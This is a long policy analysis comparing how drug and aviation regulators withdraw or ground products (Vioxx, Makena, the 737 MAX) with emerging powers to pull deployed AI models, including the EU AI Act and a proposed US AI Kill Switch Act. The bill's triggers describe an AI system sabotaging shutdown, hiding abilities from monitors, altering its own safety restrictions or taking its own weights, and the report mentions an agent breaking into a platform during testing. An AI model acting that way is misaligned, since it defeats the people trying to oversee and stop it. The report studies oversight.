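An EU drug approval initially lasts five years under a 2004 regulation. After one renewal it normally has no end date, although regulators can require a second five-year renewal on safety grounds. Conditional approvals, which rest on incomplete evidence, need renewing every year. In 2023 the European Commission proposed dropping the five-year renewal for most medicines, which would leave regulators relying almost entirely on continuous monitoring.

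Follow-up trials can answer questions that reports can't. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* found that FDA required at least one follow-up study for 97 of the 110 new drugs and biologics it approved between 2009 and 2012. But Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 follow-up commitments, or 31%. An AI authority that approved a model on condition of later tests would need a way to ensure that the tests happened.

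### Many warnings, few withdrawals

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) measured how often new dangers appear after approval. The study followed all 222 new therapeutics that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010, of which 183 were conventional drugs and 39 were biologics, which are medicines made from living cells or organisms. It tracked them until February 2017, for a median of 11.7 years, and counted three kinds of safety event.

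| Event after approval | Number |
|---|---|
| New boxed warning (the most prominent warning on a US drug label) | 61 |
| FDA safety communication | 59 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 3 |

These 123 events affected 71 of the 222 products (32%). The median time from approval to a product's first event was 4.2 years. Only three products (1.4%) left the market for safety reasons. Patient Care Online names them as the anti-inflammatory valdecoxib and the bowel drug tegaserod, both withdrawn over heart risks, and the psoriasis treatment efalizumab, which was linked to a rare brain infection.

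Downing and colleagues also looked for features, known at the time of approval, that were associated with later safety events. Products with accelerated approval, which FDA grants on early signs of benefit, had safety events at 2.2 times the rate of others. Products that FDA approved close to its deadline had them at 1.9 times the rate. Both results fit the idea that less evidence or time before approval leads to more safety events later, although they can't prove it. The study counted regulators' actions, so it doesn't show how many people the products harmed or whether the warnings protected anyone.

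Withdrawals are also rare in newer figures for cancer drugs. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 drugs from 2011 to 2020. The FDA took safety action on 36 of them, after a median of 2.2 years, but only 2 left the market for safety reasons. The 36 include drugs that only had an ordinary warning added to the label, which Downing and colleagues didn't count, so the two studies' overall rates aren't comparable.

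A drug regulator therefore usually responds to a new danger by changing how doctors use the drug. The nearest equivalent for a model is a restriction. The comparison is imperfect because a boxed warning relies on doctors who want to protect their patients, whereas a warning label on a model would not stop a criminal.

### Vioxx: five years on sale

Merck's painkiller Vioxx went on sale in the United States in 1999. The next year, a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients found several times as many heart attacks among those taking Vioxx as among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen was protecting the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't rule this out.

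FDA approved a new label describing the heart findings in April 2002, and Vioxx stayed on sale. The decisive evidence came from a trial Merck was running to see whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon. This trial did have a placebo group, and it showed about twice as many heart attacks and strokes with Vioxx. The difference emerged after roughly 18 months of treatment. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004, so the government never had to use section 505(e).

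David Graham, a scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Spontaneous reports were unlikely to reveal harm on this scale because heart attacks are so common. The first trial did produce a real warning sign, but there were two plausible explanations for it, and millions of people kept taking the drug while researchers found out which was right.

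### Makena: four years to remove a drug

The FDA granted the drug Makena accelerated approval in February 2011 for women who had already had one premature baby. The evidence was a trial in which fewer of the women given it gave birth before 37 weeks. The FDA thought this would probably mean healthier babies, and it required the company to run a larger trial to check.

That trial enrolled more than 1,700 women and took until 2019. *Makena Withdrawal?* (Brennan, 2019) reports that Makena earned more than $1 billion before the trial failed. The trial found no improvement in the babies' health and didn't confirm the reduction in early births that had justified the approval, according to FDA's *Makena (hydroxyprogesterone caproate injection) Information*.

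The rest of the process took another four years:

- **March 2019:** The company announced the results.
- **October 2019:** FDA's advisers voted 9–7 for withdrawal, with some members wanting more evidence first.
- **October 2020:** FDA proposed withdrawal, and the company asked for a hearing.
- **October 2022:** FDA held the hearing. The advisers now voted 14–1 for withdrawal, although BioPharm International's *Makena saga shows how hard it is to remove unproven drug* notes that there was little new evidence of effectiveness.
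- **6 April 2023:** FDA withdrew the approval.

FDA withdrew Makena without having to show that it was especially dangerous, reasoning that no level of risk is justified when a drug has no proven benefit. The decision was still difficult because no other drug was approved for the women it was meant to treat.

The withdrawal of Makena's approval didn't include a recall of the stock already in pharmacies and doctors' offices. FDA acknowledged in its announcement that this stock remained and suggested that patients with questions talk to their healthcare provider.

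Congress changed the rules for accelerated approval in December 2022, between the hearing and the final decision. FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, and companies must report on the trial's progress about every six months. The reform also replaced the trial-like hearing with a shorter process, in which the company still gets notice and an explanation, a meeting with senior officials and a written appeal, and the public can comment. The changes don't apply to ordinary approvals, which FDA still withdraws under section 505(e).

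Accelerated approval is probably the closest match in medicine to approving an AI model today. In both cases, the authority has to rely on an indirect measure, such as using early births to judge babies' health or a score on hacking puzzles to judge the risk of real attacks. Makena shows the danger of approving a product on such evidence and counting on a quick withdrawal if the evidence turns out to be misleading. The company can keep selling the product throughout the dispute, so it gains from delay.

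### Where AI differs from medicine

A drug's chemistry stays the same after approval, so regulators can combine the experiences of thousands of patients. Carpenter and Ezell argue that this is much harder with AI, because customers and outsiders can change a model's behaviour through fine-tuning or new scaffolds. If a bank reports that its version of a model leaked passwords, the fault may lie in the model, the bank's changes or the tools around it. An authority would have to identify the source of the fault before deciding what to stop.

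Califano could also estimate deaths by multiplying the number of phenformin users by a death rate. This method doesn't work for misuse of an AI model, which might have 100 million harmless users and one who uses it to attack a hospital. The victims may never have used the model and may not know it was involved. A doctor can ask a sick patient which drugs they take, but a company that loses money to a fraudulent email usually can't tell which model wrote it, or whether any model did. For a model served over an API, the developer's logs can provide some of this information.

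Section 505(e) reflects the same assumption about who gets hurt, because its safety findings concern a drug's approved conditions of use. An AI law modeled on it would need to cover foreseeable misuse explicitly, since no authority would approve a model for uses such as hacking hospitals.

In 2017 the FDA asked Endo to stop selling Opana ER, an opioid painkiller, and Endo agreed. People were injecting the drug, which had contributed to an outbreak of HIV and hepatitis C among those who shared needles. The FDA had weighed harm from misuse, including infections that could spread to people who had never taken the drug, but it could still count patients and trace them to one product.

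Carpenter and Ezell doubt that AI is ready for FDA-style approval. They think the biggest obstacles are enforcing the rules and the lack of established measures of catastrophic risk. Drug regulators usually know what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and have good methods for measuring how often it does. AI regulators may face dangers that nobody has identified, let alone assigned a probability. This makes withdrawal difficult as well as approval, because an authority that couldn't measure a risk when it approved a model may still be unable to show later that the risk has become unacceptable.

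One argument for the FDA pattern is that requiring approval strengthens the regulator's later powers. A company that must test its product to get approval creates a record that the regulator can compare with later evidence. The company also has a reason to cooperate when the regulator contacts it about an old product. Carpenter and Ezell accept both points and say that the conditions for AI approval could develop over time through better tests and lighter rules, such as reporting requirements.

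Carpenter and Ezell also point out that American drug regulation began with removal. A law of 1906 let the federal government inspect medicines and take them off the market, but most drugs needed no review before sale until the 1930s. AI regulation could develop in the same order, with regulators gaining the power to stop a deployed model before any approval system exists. But the early drug laws improved largely in response to disasters. Carpenter and Ezell warn that the worst AI risks might leave a situation that is hard to escape. If so, an authority would need to learn how to act before the first disaster.

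## How do aviation regulators ground an aircraft, and what did the 737 MAX show?

The FDA needed four years to take Makena off the market, but aviation authorities can ground every aircraft of one type in an afternoon. They also routinely order smaller repairs to aircraft already in service, and they continue to scrutinize a design after approving it. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may reinspect any civil aircraft at any time, according to the Government Publishing Office (GPO).

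### The airworthiness directive

The FAA's main tool is the airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, engine, propeller or appliance. eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives* (2002) gives the legal test, which is in Part 39 of the federal aviation rules. The FAA must find that a product is unsafe and that others built to the same design probably have the same problem or will develop it. If a bolt cracks because the design puts too much load on it, the FAA can act against the whole type, but if it cracks because a mechanic overtightened it, the other aircraft are probably fine and no directive is needed. The FAA doesn't have to wait for a crash or prove that the manufacturer broke a rule.

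A directive can require inspections, repairs or limits on how operators use the aircraft. Each directive sets a deadline, which may be a number of months or flight hours, or "before further flight". If an operator misses the deadline, each flight until it complies is a separate violation of the law. Anyone can propose a different fix or deadline, but needs the responsible FAA manager's approval to use it.

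Directives also cover aircraft their owners have modified. If a modification makes the required repair impossible, the owner must propose another way to remove the danger or show that the modification has already removed it. A law on AI models would need a similar clause, because customers fine-tune models and build them into their own products.

According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*, the agency normally publishes a proposed directive, takes public comments and then publishes a final rule. If the danger is imminent, it can adopt the rule first and take comments later. It can also send registered owners and operators an emergency directive that takes effect as soon as the FAA issues it. The manufacturer must report defects to the FAA, design the correction and build it into new aircraft, while owners and operators must make sure that their existing aircraft comply.

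### How a grounding differs

A directive to inspect or repair usually specifies a fault and its fix, and the aircraft can often keep flying until the deadline, whereas a grounding stops flights at once, sometimes before anyone knows what the fix is.

The legal form of a grounding varies. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 with an airworthiness directive, *Suspension of Flight Operations* (2019). The FAA used a separate power to issue immediate orders in an emergency, and published its order as *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019).

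Under the American order, aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing but couldn't take off again. Airlines could get permits to fly empty aircraft to storage or repair, and the FAA could issue experimental certificates to let Boeing test design changes. An airline that disobeyed could lose its licence to operate. Anyone with a substantial interest in the order had 60 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court.

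Similar exceptions would make sense for AI. A developer has to run a suspended model to repair it. If an AI agent is halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system, stopping it instantly could do more harm than letting it reach a safe point.

### Lion Air and the emergency directive

The FAA certified the first 737 MAX on 8 March 2017 as a new version of a design it had first approved in 1967. The MAX had larger engines, which made it less stable in some situations. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high, and a single faulty sensor could activate it.

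On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS.

The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November, according to FlightGlobal. It reminded pilots of the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, the moving part of the tail that MCAS controlled, but did not change the software. Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA in 2019, later told Congress that by then the agency had decided on a design change as the permanent solution. The directive was therefore an interim measure, like the cap on Heron's run length, to limit the risk while engineers worked on a repair.

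### How the FAA estimated the risk of waiting

In December 2018 the FAA calculated how many people might die if nobody changed MCAS. It used its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), which in simplified form works like this:

*expected deaths = aircraft × years in service × failures per aircraft per year × chance that a failure causes a crash × deaths per crash*

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, gives the inputs to the FAA's estimate. The FAA assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft with a lifetime of 30 years. It also assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly when MCAS activated by mistake, and that a crash would kill everyone on board, plus five people on the ground for every 100 in the aircraft. From these inputs, it estimated that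 there would be more than 15 fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths, even with the emergency directive in force.

These rounded figures imply about one false activation for every 96 aircraft-years. A fleet of 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years adds up to 144,000 aircraft-years. If one false activation in 100 ends in a crash, 15 crashes correspond to 1,500 false activations. The figures also imply an average of about 193 deaths per crash.

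The committee described this as one fatal crash every two years. That is the average for a fleet of 4,800, but fewer than 400 of the aircraft were in service by March 2019, and the FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July. Suppose that 400 aircraft flew for the seven months from December to July. That is about 233 aircraft-years, with 2.4 false activations. The expected number of crashes then depends on how often pilots fail:

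| Pilots who fail to respond properly | Expected crashes in seven months | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 0.02 | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.24 | 47 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.2 | 234 |

These short-term figures are illustrative and are not the FAA's. They would be a third lower if the fleet's lifetime was about 45 years, as Good Morning America reported. But they help explain how officials could see a forecast of 15 crashes and still let the aircraft fly. The chance of another crash before the fix was roughly 1 in 40 under the FAA's assumption about pilots, but more than 1 in 2 if half the pilots failed.

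The FAA had little basis for its figure. In a simulator test years earlier, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation and called the result "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared this with the FAA or with airlines. One test of one pilot can't establish a failure rate, but the result was a good reason to doubt that 99 out of 100 pilots would succeed.

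Congress later ordered an independent review of the method, which the National Academies published as *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022). The reviewers found that TARAM had no proper way to assess crew reliability and that most of its inputs had no measure of uncertainty. The FAA had only one recognised expert in the method. The reviewers couldn't judge the 737 MAX calculation because FAA managers declined to discuss it with them.

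TARAM would have been more useful if it had produced a range. Officials who saw an estimate of 0.02 to 1.2 crashes would have known that they needed better data on pilots before relying on them. An AI authority would face the same problem if it let a developer keep a dangerous model in service behind a filter, based on a guess that the filter would stop 99% of attacks.

### Why the interim measure failed

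The directive was a written reminder that depended on pilots recognising the fault and reacting in seconds, and it could do little about the many alarms they might face at once. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American accidents, found that the pilots in both crashes had faced this problem, Good Morning America reports.

Boeing also delivered nearly 150 more aircraft in the five months after the Lion Air crash, which brought the fleet to 387 and put more people at risk. The FAA could have limited this exposure by stopping deliveries until the fix was ready. For an AI model, the equivalent would be to stop the developer from taking on new customers while it works on a fix.

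The FAA defended its decision by saying that it had used the risk analysis to validate the directive, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, told the committee's staff that pilots are part of the system and that the agency relies on them to do certain things. Every airliner depends on its pilots, and many directives that rely on them work. But in February 2019 Bahrami and his colleagues were still describing the Lion Air crash to members of Congress as a "one-off", although the FAA's own analysis had predicted more crashes.

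Regulators still use measures of this kind. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general urged the FAA to warn pilots about an engine device on the 737 MAX and ensure that airlines train them for smoke in the cockpit. The aircraft keep flying while a permanent fix is pending. The inspector general found that training simulators didn't adequately reproduce the problem.

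### Three days in March 2019

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The main authorities reacted in this order:

- **11 March:** China grounded the type. The FAA told other countries that it had no data on which to take action.
- **12 March:** Australia, Britain, Singapore and others followed. EASA's suspension took effect at 19:00 UTC, which was 3 p.m. in Washington. Three hours later, the FAA repeated that it had no basis for a grounding.
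- **13 March:** The FAA grounded the type at 3 p.m.

Bahrami changed his mind after an urgent call with Boeing on the third morning. Boeing's staff showed him the overlaid flight paths from the two crashes. They also had a part from the wreckage showing that the wing flaps were up, the position in which MCAS can activate. In its order, the FAA cited this evidence along with new satellite data, and concluded only that the two accidents might have a shared cause.

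The authorities disagreed mainly about whether to act without proof. EASA suspended flights while investigators were still establishing the exact causes of the first crash. The FAA wanted positive evidence of a link before it would act. Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) notes that the FAA had last grounded a new type in 2013, when batteries caught fire on the Boeing 787. Nobody died in those fires, so the FAA had grounded an aircraft before without waiting for deaths.

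AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* reports that a 2023 review found that senior officials had not overruled their staff, and that the FAA had delayed grounding the aircraft to get and interpret more detailed data. The inspector general still recommended that the FAA document how it makes such decisions, according to HSToday. An authority with no agreed rule for acting under uncertainty has to invent one during an emergency, while a manufacturer holds some of the best evidence.

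### Twenty months on the ground

The FAA had expected a fix for MCAS in July 2019, but the 737 MAX didn't return until November 2020. Some of the delay came from problems that nobody had been looking for when the grounding began. Bundles of wires ran too close together in about 12 places. Updated software stopped the flight control computers from starting properly. Boeing also found rags, tools and other debris in about half of the undelivered aircraft it inspected. None appeared to have contributed to the crashes, but they gave regulators more to check.

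The FAA lifted the ban on 18 November 2020 (*737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order*, 2020) and replaced it with an airworthiness directive. Before flying the aircraft again, airlines had to make the required changes to each one, complete maintenance and train their pilots. The FAA checked Boeing's design changes itself, although it normally delegates much of this work to the company.

A later grounding went much faster, after a panel called a door plug blew out of a 737-9 over Portland, Oregon, on 5 January 2024. The FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024) records that the agency grounded 171 aircraft the next day. Within weeks the FAA had approved an inspection, and each aircraft could return to service once it passed. Inspectors could clear aircraft one at a time because faulty assembly may affect only some of them. They couldn't do this with MCAS, because every aircraft had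 the same design.

Like a design fault in an aircraft, a flaw in a model's weights is present in every exact copy, so an authority gains nothing by inspecting the copies separately. Because the filters and tools around the weights can differ between customers, an authority might be able to clear some customers' systems before others.

### What the regulator left to Boeing

American law lets the FAA appoint a manufacturer's employees to check, on the agency's behalf, that a design meets the rules. Boeing's staff did most of this work for the 737 MAX. The arrangement lets a regulator employ fewer engineers than the industry does, but makes it depend on the manufacturer to point out what is new or dangerous.

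Boeing presented MCAS as a modification of a system on the previous 737, so the FAA didn't treat it as a priority. Boeing then changed the software during development. The inspector general found that the company submitted no certification documents detailing the change, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*. The FAA's flight test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training did not. The agency first reviewed MCAS in detail in January 2019, after the Lion Air crash. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight* reports that the agency's engineers hadn't fully understood the system until then.

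Even that review found no violation of the rules. The draft report of February 2019 recorded some assumptions that Boeing had made and the FAA had accepted, and suggested improvements, but required no corrective action. The FAA never finished it. The House committee's Democratic staff blamed "regulatory capture", meaning that the agency had come to serve the company it regulated. The inspector general concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the process had serious gaps. In both accounts, an aircraft with a deadly flaw had complied with the rules as the FAA applied them.

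Like Boeing, AI developers know far more about their products than any authority does. A developer that describes a significant change as small could avoid a closer look under the EU code's exception for "similarly safe or safer" models, whether or not it meant to mislead anyone.

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020. Manufacturers must now give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA can't delegate checks on critical design features until it has examined the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will react. The Act also strengthened staffing in the division that oversees Boeing, according to Insurance Journal (2021).

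These changes address the main failures in the MCAS case, but new legal powers don't guarantee good oversight. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded that these processes were not effective. The audit covered Boeing's production, so it doesn't show whether the new rules for approving designs have worked.

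### The Airbus A320 software directive

The closest match in aviation to rolling back an AI model came in November 2025. A month earlier, a JetBlue A320 had suddenly pitched down without pilot input, injuring several people. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight control computer running a recent version of its software.

On 28 November, Airbus alerted airlines, and EASA issued an emergency directive requiring operators to replace or modify the affected computers before the aircraft carried passengers again. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, more than half of the A320 family in service. Most could be repaired by reinstalling the previous version of the software, which took a few hours, but some older aircraft needed new hardware. By 1 December, Airbus said fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the repair.

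This repair directive in effect grounded the aircraft immediately, but each one could fly again as soon as technicians had finished the repair. The work went quickly because Airbus had linked the fault to one version of the software and still had an earlier version with a long record of use.

A developer could do the same if an update made its model dangerous, provided it had kept the old version and its customers' products still worked with that version. Rolling back would not help if outsiders had found a better way to use abilities that both versions had. It could make things worse if the old version had weaker safeguards.

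### Where the comparison breaks down

Aviation authorities can find the aircraft they want to stop. When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, it knew that 59 airlines operated 387 of them, including 74 at American carriers. A developer that serves its AI model over an API can count the accounts that use it, although one criminal group may hold hundreds of them. If a model's weights are public, nobody can list all the copies, because anyone who downloads the weights can copy them again.

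Crashes are also hard to miss. Investigators get wreckage, flight recorders and satellite tracks, and they can compare one accident with another. Misuse of a model seldom leaves such clear evidence. Even with nearly ideal evidence by comparison, the FAA didn't ground the 737 MAX until after a second crash.

TARAM also assumes that failures arrive at a fairly predictable rate. That is reasonable for a sensor, which is no more likely to fail when the crew is inexperienced. Attackers, however, look for the weakest target, and once they find a method that works, they can repeat and share it. A jailbreak that nobody used last month may produce thousands of harmful answers this week. TARAM fits accidental errors better. If a model gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in a million, for example, an authority could multiply that rate by the number of conversations and the share of users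 likely to follow the advice.

An API-served model is easier to control than an aircraft in one respect, because its developer can change it or switch it off for every customer from its own servers. Airlines around the world had to modify each 737 MAX and train its pilots.

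## Who can order a deployed model off the market?

A developer can switch off an API-served model within hours, but few governments have a law that lets them order this. The European Union has one for general-purpose models, and China and South Korea can stop AI services that break their rules. The US government relies mostly on voluntary agreements with developers, although members of Congress have proposed four bills that would let officials halt a dangerous model.

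### The European Commission's powers

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do it. The evaluation can check whether the provider (usually the developer) is following the Act, or investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger from the most capable models that could affect the public or the EU market on a large scale.

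Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask a provider, "where necessary and appropriate", to meet its ordinary duties under the Act, or to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it.

Read literally, Article 93 lets the Commission ask for a recall without evaluating the model, because only the clause about reducing a risk mentions an evaluation and a serious concern. This is odd, since a recall is one of the strictest measures in the article. But EU law requires official measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably expect strong evidence before it accepted the removal of a model that millions of people use.

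The Commission's AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers measures to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. If Calder, the fictional developer of Heron, offered to cap the length of each run, the Commission could make the cap a legal obligation. This could be much faster than a contested case, but the Commission might accept a measure that doesn't work, as the FAA did with its emergency directive on the 737 MAX.

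### What a "request" compels

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to carry out a measure requested under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

A fine doesn't force a developer to switch a model off, though. If the model earns more than the fine, the developer could leave it running and argue its case. The Act uses stronger language for AI systems, which national authorities can *require* a company to withdraw or recall.

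The Act also doesn't say what recalling a model would involve, since Article 3 defines "recall" only for AI systems. The Commission could instead list the steps it wants, such as closing the API to users in the EU, ending licences and telling business customers to delete their copies of the weights. But Article 93 applies only to providers, so a request wouldn't bind a bank that holds its own copy of the weights. The developer would have to rely on its contract with the bank to get that copy deleted.

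### Testing the model and hearing the developer

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the Commission's procedure for evaluations and fines. It took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission's power to fine these providers began. The procedure was only about four months old in early December, and it didn't yet exist when the US government acted against Fable 5 in June.

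The regulation lets the Commission ask for much deeper access than an ordinary customer has. Its testers can get the source code, the weights and the hosting infrastructure, and can inspect and change the system's state while they use it. They can have every level of access that the provider gives its own staff. The Commission can also set minimum speeds, so that a provider can't grant access but make the model too slow to test properly.

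If necessary, the Commission can make the provider turn off logging of the testers' activity. This protects both the testers' privacy and the test itself, because a provider that could read the questions might train its model to pass them without making it safer.

When the Commission chooses outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with the provider, or any other provider, in the previous 12 months. This could make it harder to appoint some of the most experienced testers, because outside groups often test models under agreements with developers.

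Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. It can extend the deadline if the provider gives a good reason. The provider can see the evidence, although some confidential documents are open only to its outside lawyers and technical experts. These steps protect a company from a careless decision, but they are too slow for an attack that is under way.

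### Interim measures

The regulation has a faster procedure for emergencies. Under Article 5(3), the European Commission can order interim measures before opening proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. These measures can stop a provider from making a model available on the market. The Commission needs only a *prima facie* finding of infringement, meaning that the provider seems, on a first look at the evidence, to have broken the Act.

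This is the closest EU equivalent to grounding an aircraft, but the FAA needs to find only a danger, while the Commission must also find an apparent breach. The Commission could often find one, because the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a dangerous model suggests that its developer didn't do enough. The evidence of a breach would be weaker if an outsider published a tool that made Heron better at hacking, and Calder reported it at once and started work on a fix.

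The Act gives developers until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 comply with its rules. Until then, the Commission may struggle to show that one of these models infringes them.

A developer might also challenge the power itself. The AI Act only lets the Commission *request* the withdrawal of a model. The power to *order* one off the market comes from a regulation the Commission adopted under two provisions about the details of evaluations and fines. EU law doesn't let the Commission add essential new elements to an Act through such a regulation. The Commission could reply that an interim measure only brings forward a withdrawal it can already seek under Article 93. If a developer sued, its model would stay off the market during the case unless a judge suspended the order.

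The regulation contains no time limit for interim measures and no procedure for lifting them. The right to 21 days' notice applies to preliminary findings about fines, so a provider can't count on it before an urgent order.

The Commission can also reopen a closed case if earlier measures prove ineffective, the provider breaks a binding commitment, the information behind the decision turns out to be wrong or incomplete, or there is a "significant change to the systemic risks" of the model. A new tool that greatly improved an old model could count as such a change.

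### The United States: voluntary reviews

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the order as setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies. The order asked companies to take part in tests of their models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and provided for access up to 30 days before wider release, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Developers can decline to take part, and reviewing new models before release does little about models already in use.

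In September the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with Trump under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. The accord is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing" in the industry (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). The White House has since created a Super Intelligence Force, which gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, in the AI newsletter Transformer, 2026). Auditors can warn the government about a model, but they can't order it off the market.

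Developers may have less freedom in practice than the word "voluntary" suggests. Hashim and colleagues write that a law requiring approval before each release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, developers already wait for the government's consent, but no law lists the grounds for refusal or gives developers a right of appeal.

Officials can also use laws written for other purposes, as the Commerce Department did with export controls in June. The four bills would create powers specifically for dealing with dangerous AI.

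### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the House of Representatives, has the most detailed shutdown procedure. It would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, or suspend particular accounts. If a serious incident occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these controls, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

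The bill calls such an event a "covered incident". Outside structured testing, any of the following would count:

- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
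- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights without permission.

Some of these triggers are broad. An AI agent that hid a small mistake from its monitoring software could meet the third one without hurting anybody. But the bill requires any order to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and a range of milder measures, such as slowing the model down, disabling one ability, or moving customers to an earlier version.

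The triggers are weaker against misuse. If criminals used Heron to break into a company, the model would be doing what its users wanted. An official might argue that the attack met the second or fourth trigger because Calder hadn't intended it, but the bill doesn't define "operator" or make clear whether a criminal customer's intent counts. A newly discovered jailbreak wouldn't by itself be an incident.

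A bad test result wouldn't be enough for an emergency order either. The bill requires the Secretary to determine that an incident "has occurred" before issuing one. It mentions "evidence of a credible risk" only where it describes the controls that companies might have to build. Under this bill, the authority in the Heron example couldn't have used the emergency power in June, when its only evidence was a new test result.

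The exclusion of testing also means that the bill might not cover the incident that gave it much of its urgency. Lieu and Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, that attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill covers incidents outside testing and systems that companies offer to others.

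An order would take effect while the company contested it:

1. The company carries out the order as soon as practicable. It must preserve the weights and records of the model's activity, notify users where it can, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied.
2. The Secretary checks this through an audit, system records, an inspection or another technical review, and reports to Congress.
3. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary has five days to answer. If no answer comes, the request fails.
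4. The company can take the case to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

The requirement to preserve the weights is sensible, since investigators may need the model to find out what went wrong. But the bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for allowing the model back on the market. A company whose first appeal failed would have to persuade the Secretary to lift the order or win in court.

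A company that disobeyed an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a chance for a hearing. The maximum for other violations is $2 million a day. These sums would hurt a company that earns $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, but would matter less to one that earns $36.5 billion a year, or $100 million a day. The government could also ask a federal court to step in, which might be more effective against a company willing to pay the penalties.

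The bill covers systems whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing at US cloud prices. It applies only if the company also offers the system to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Models that meet these conditions are covered even if they came out before the bill became law.

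The revenue test could leave new models uncovered at first, depending on what "such technology" means. If it means all of a company's large AI systems, the company's newest model is covered from its first day. If it means a single model, one released in March 2027 would have no 2026 revenue and could go uncovered until January 2028, by which time its developer may have replaced it. The Secretary would have to update the definitions every year and could remove the ambiguity then.

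Supporters also argue that the bill would be good for business. In a statement released by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares shutdown controls to the brakes that allow cars to go fast. He expects developers with good controls to win customers in areas where mistakes have serious consequences.

### The SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills

The other three proposals would let the government act on evidence of danger before an incident. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ over who tests a model and whether the developer needs permission to release it.

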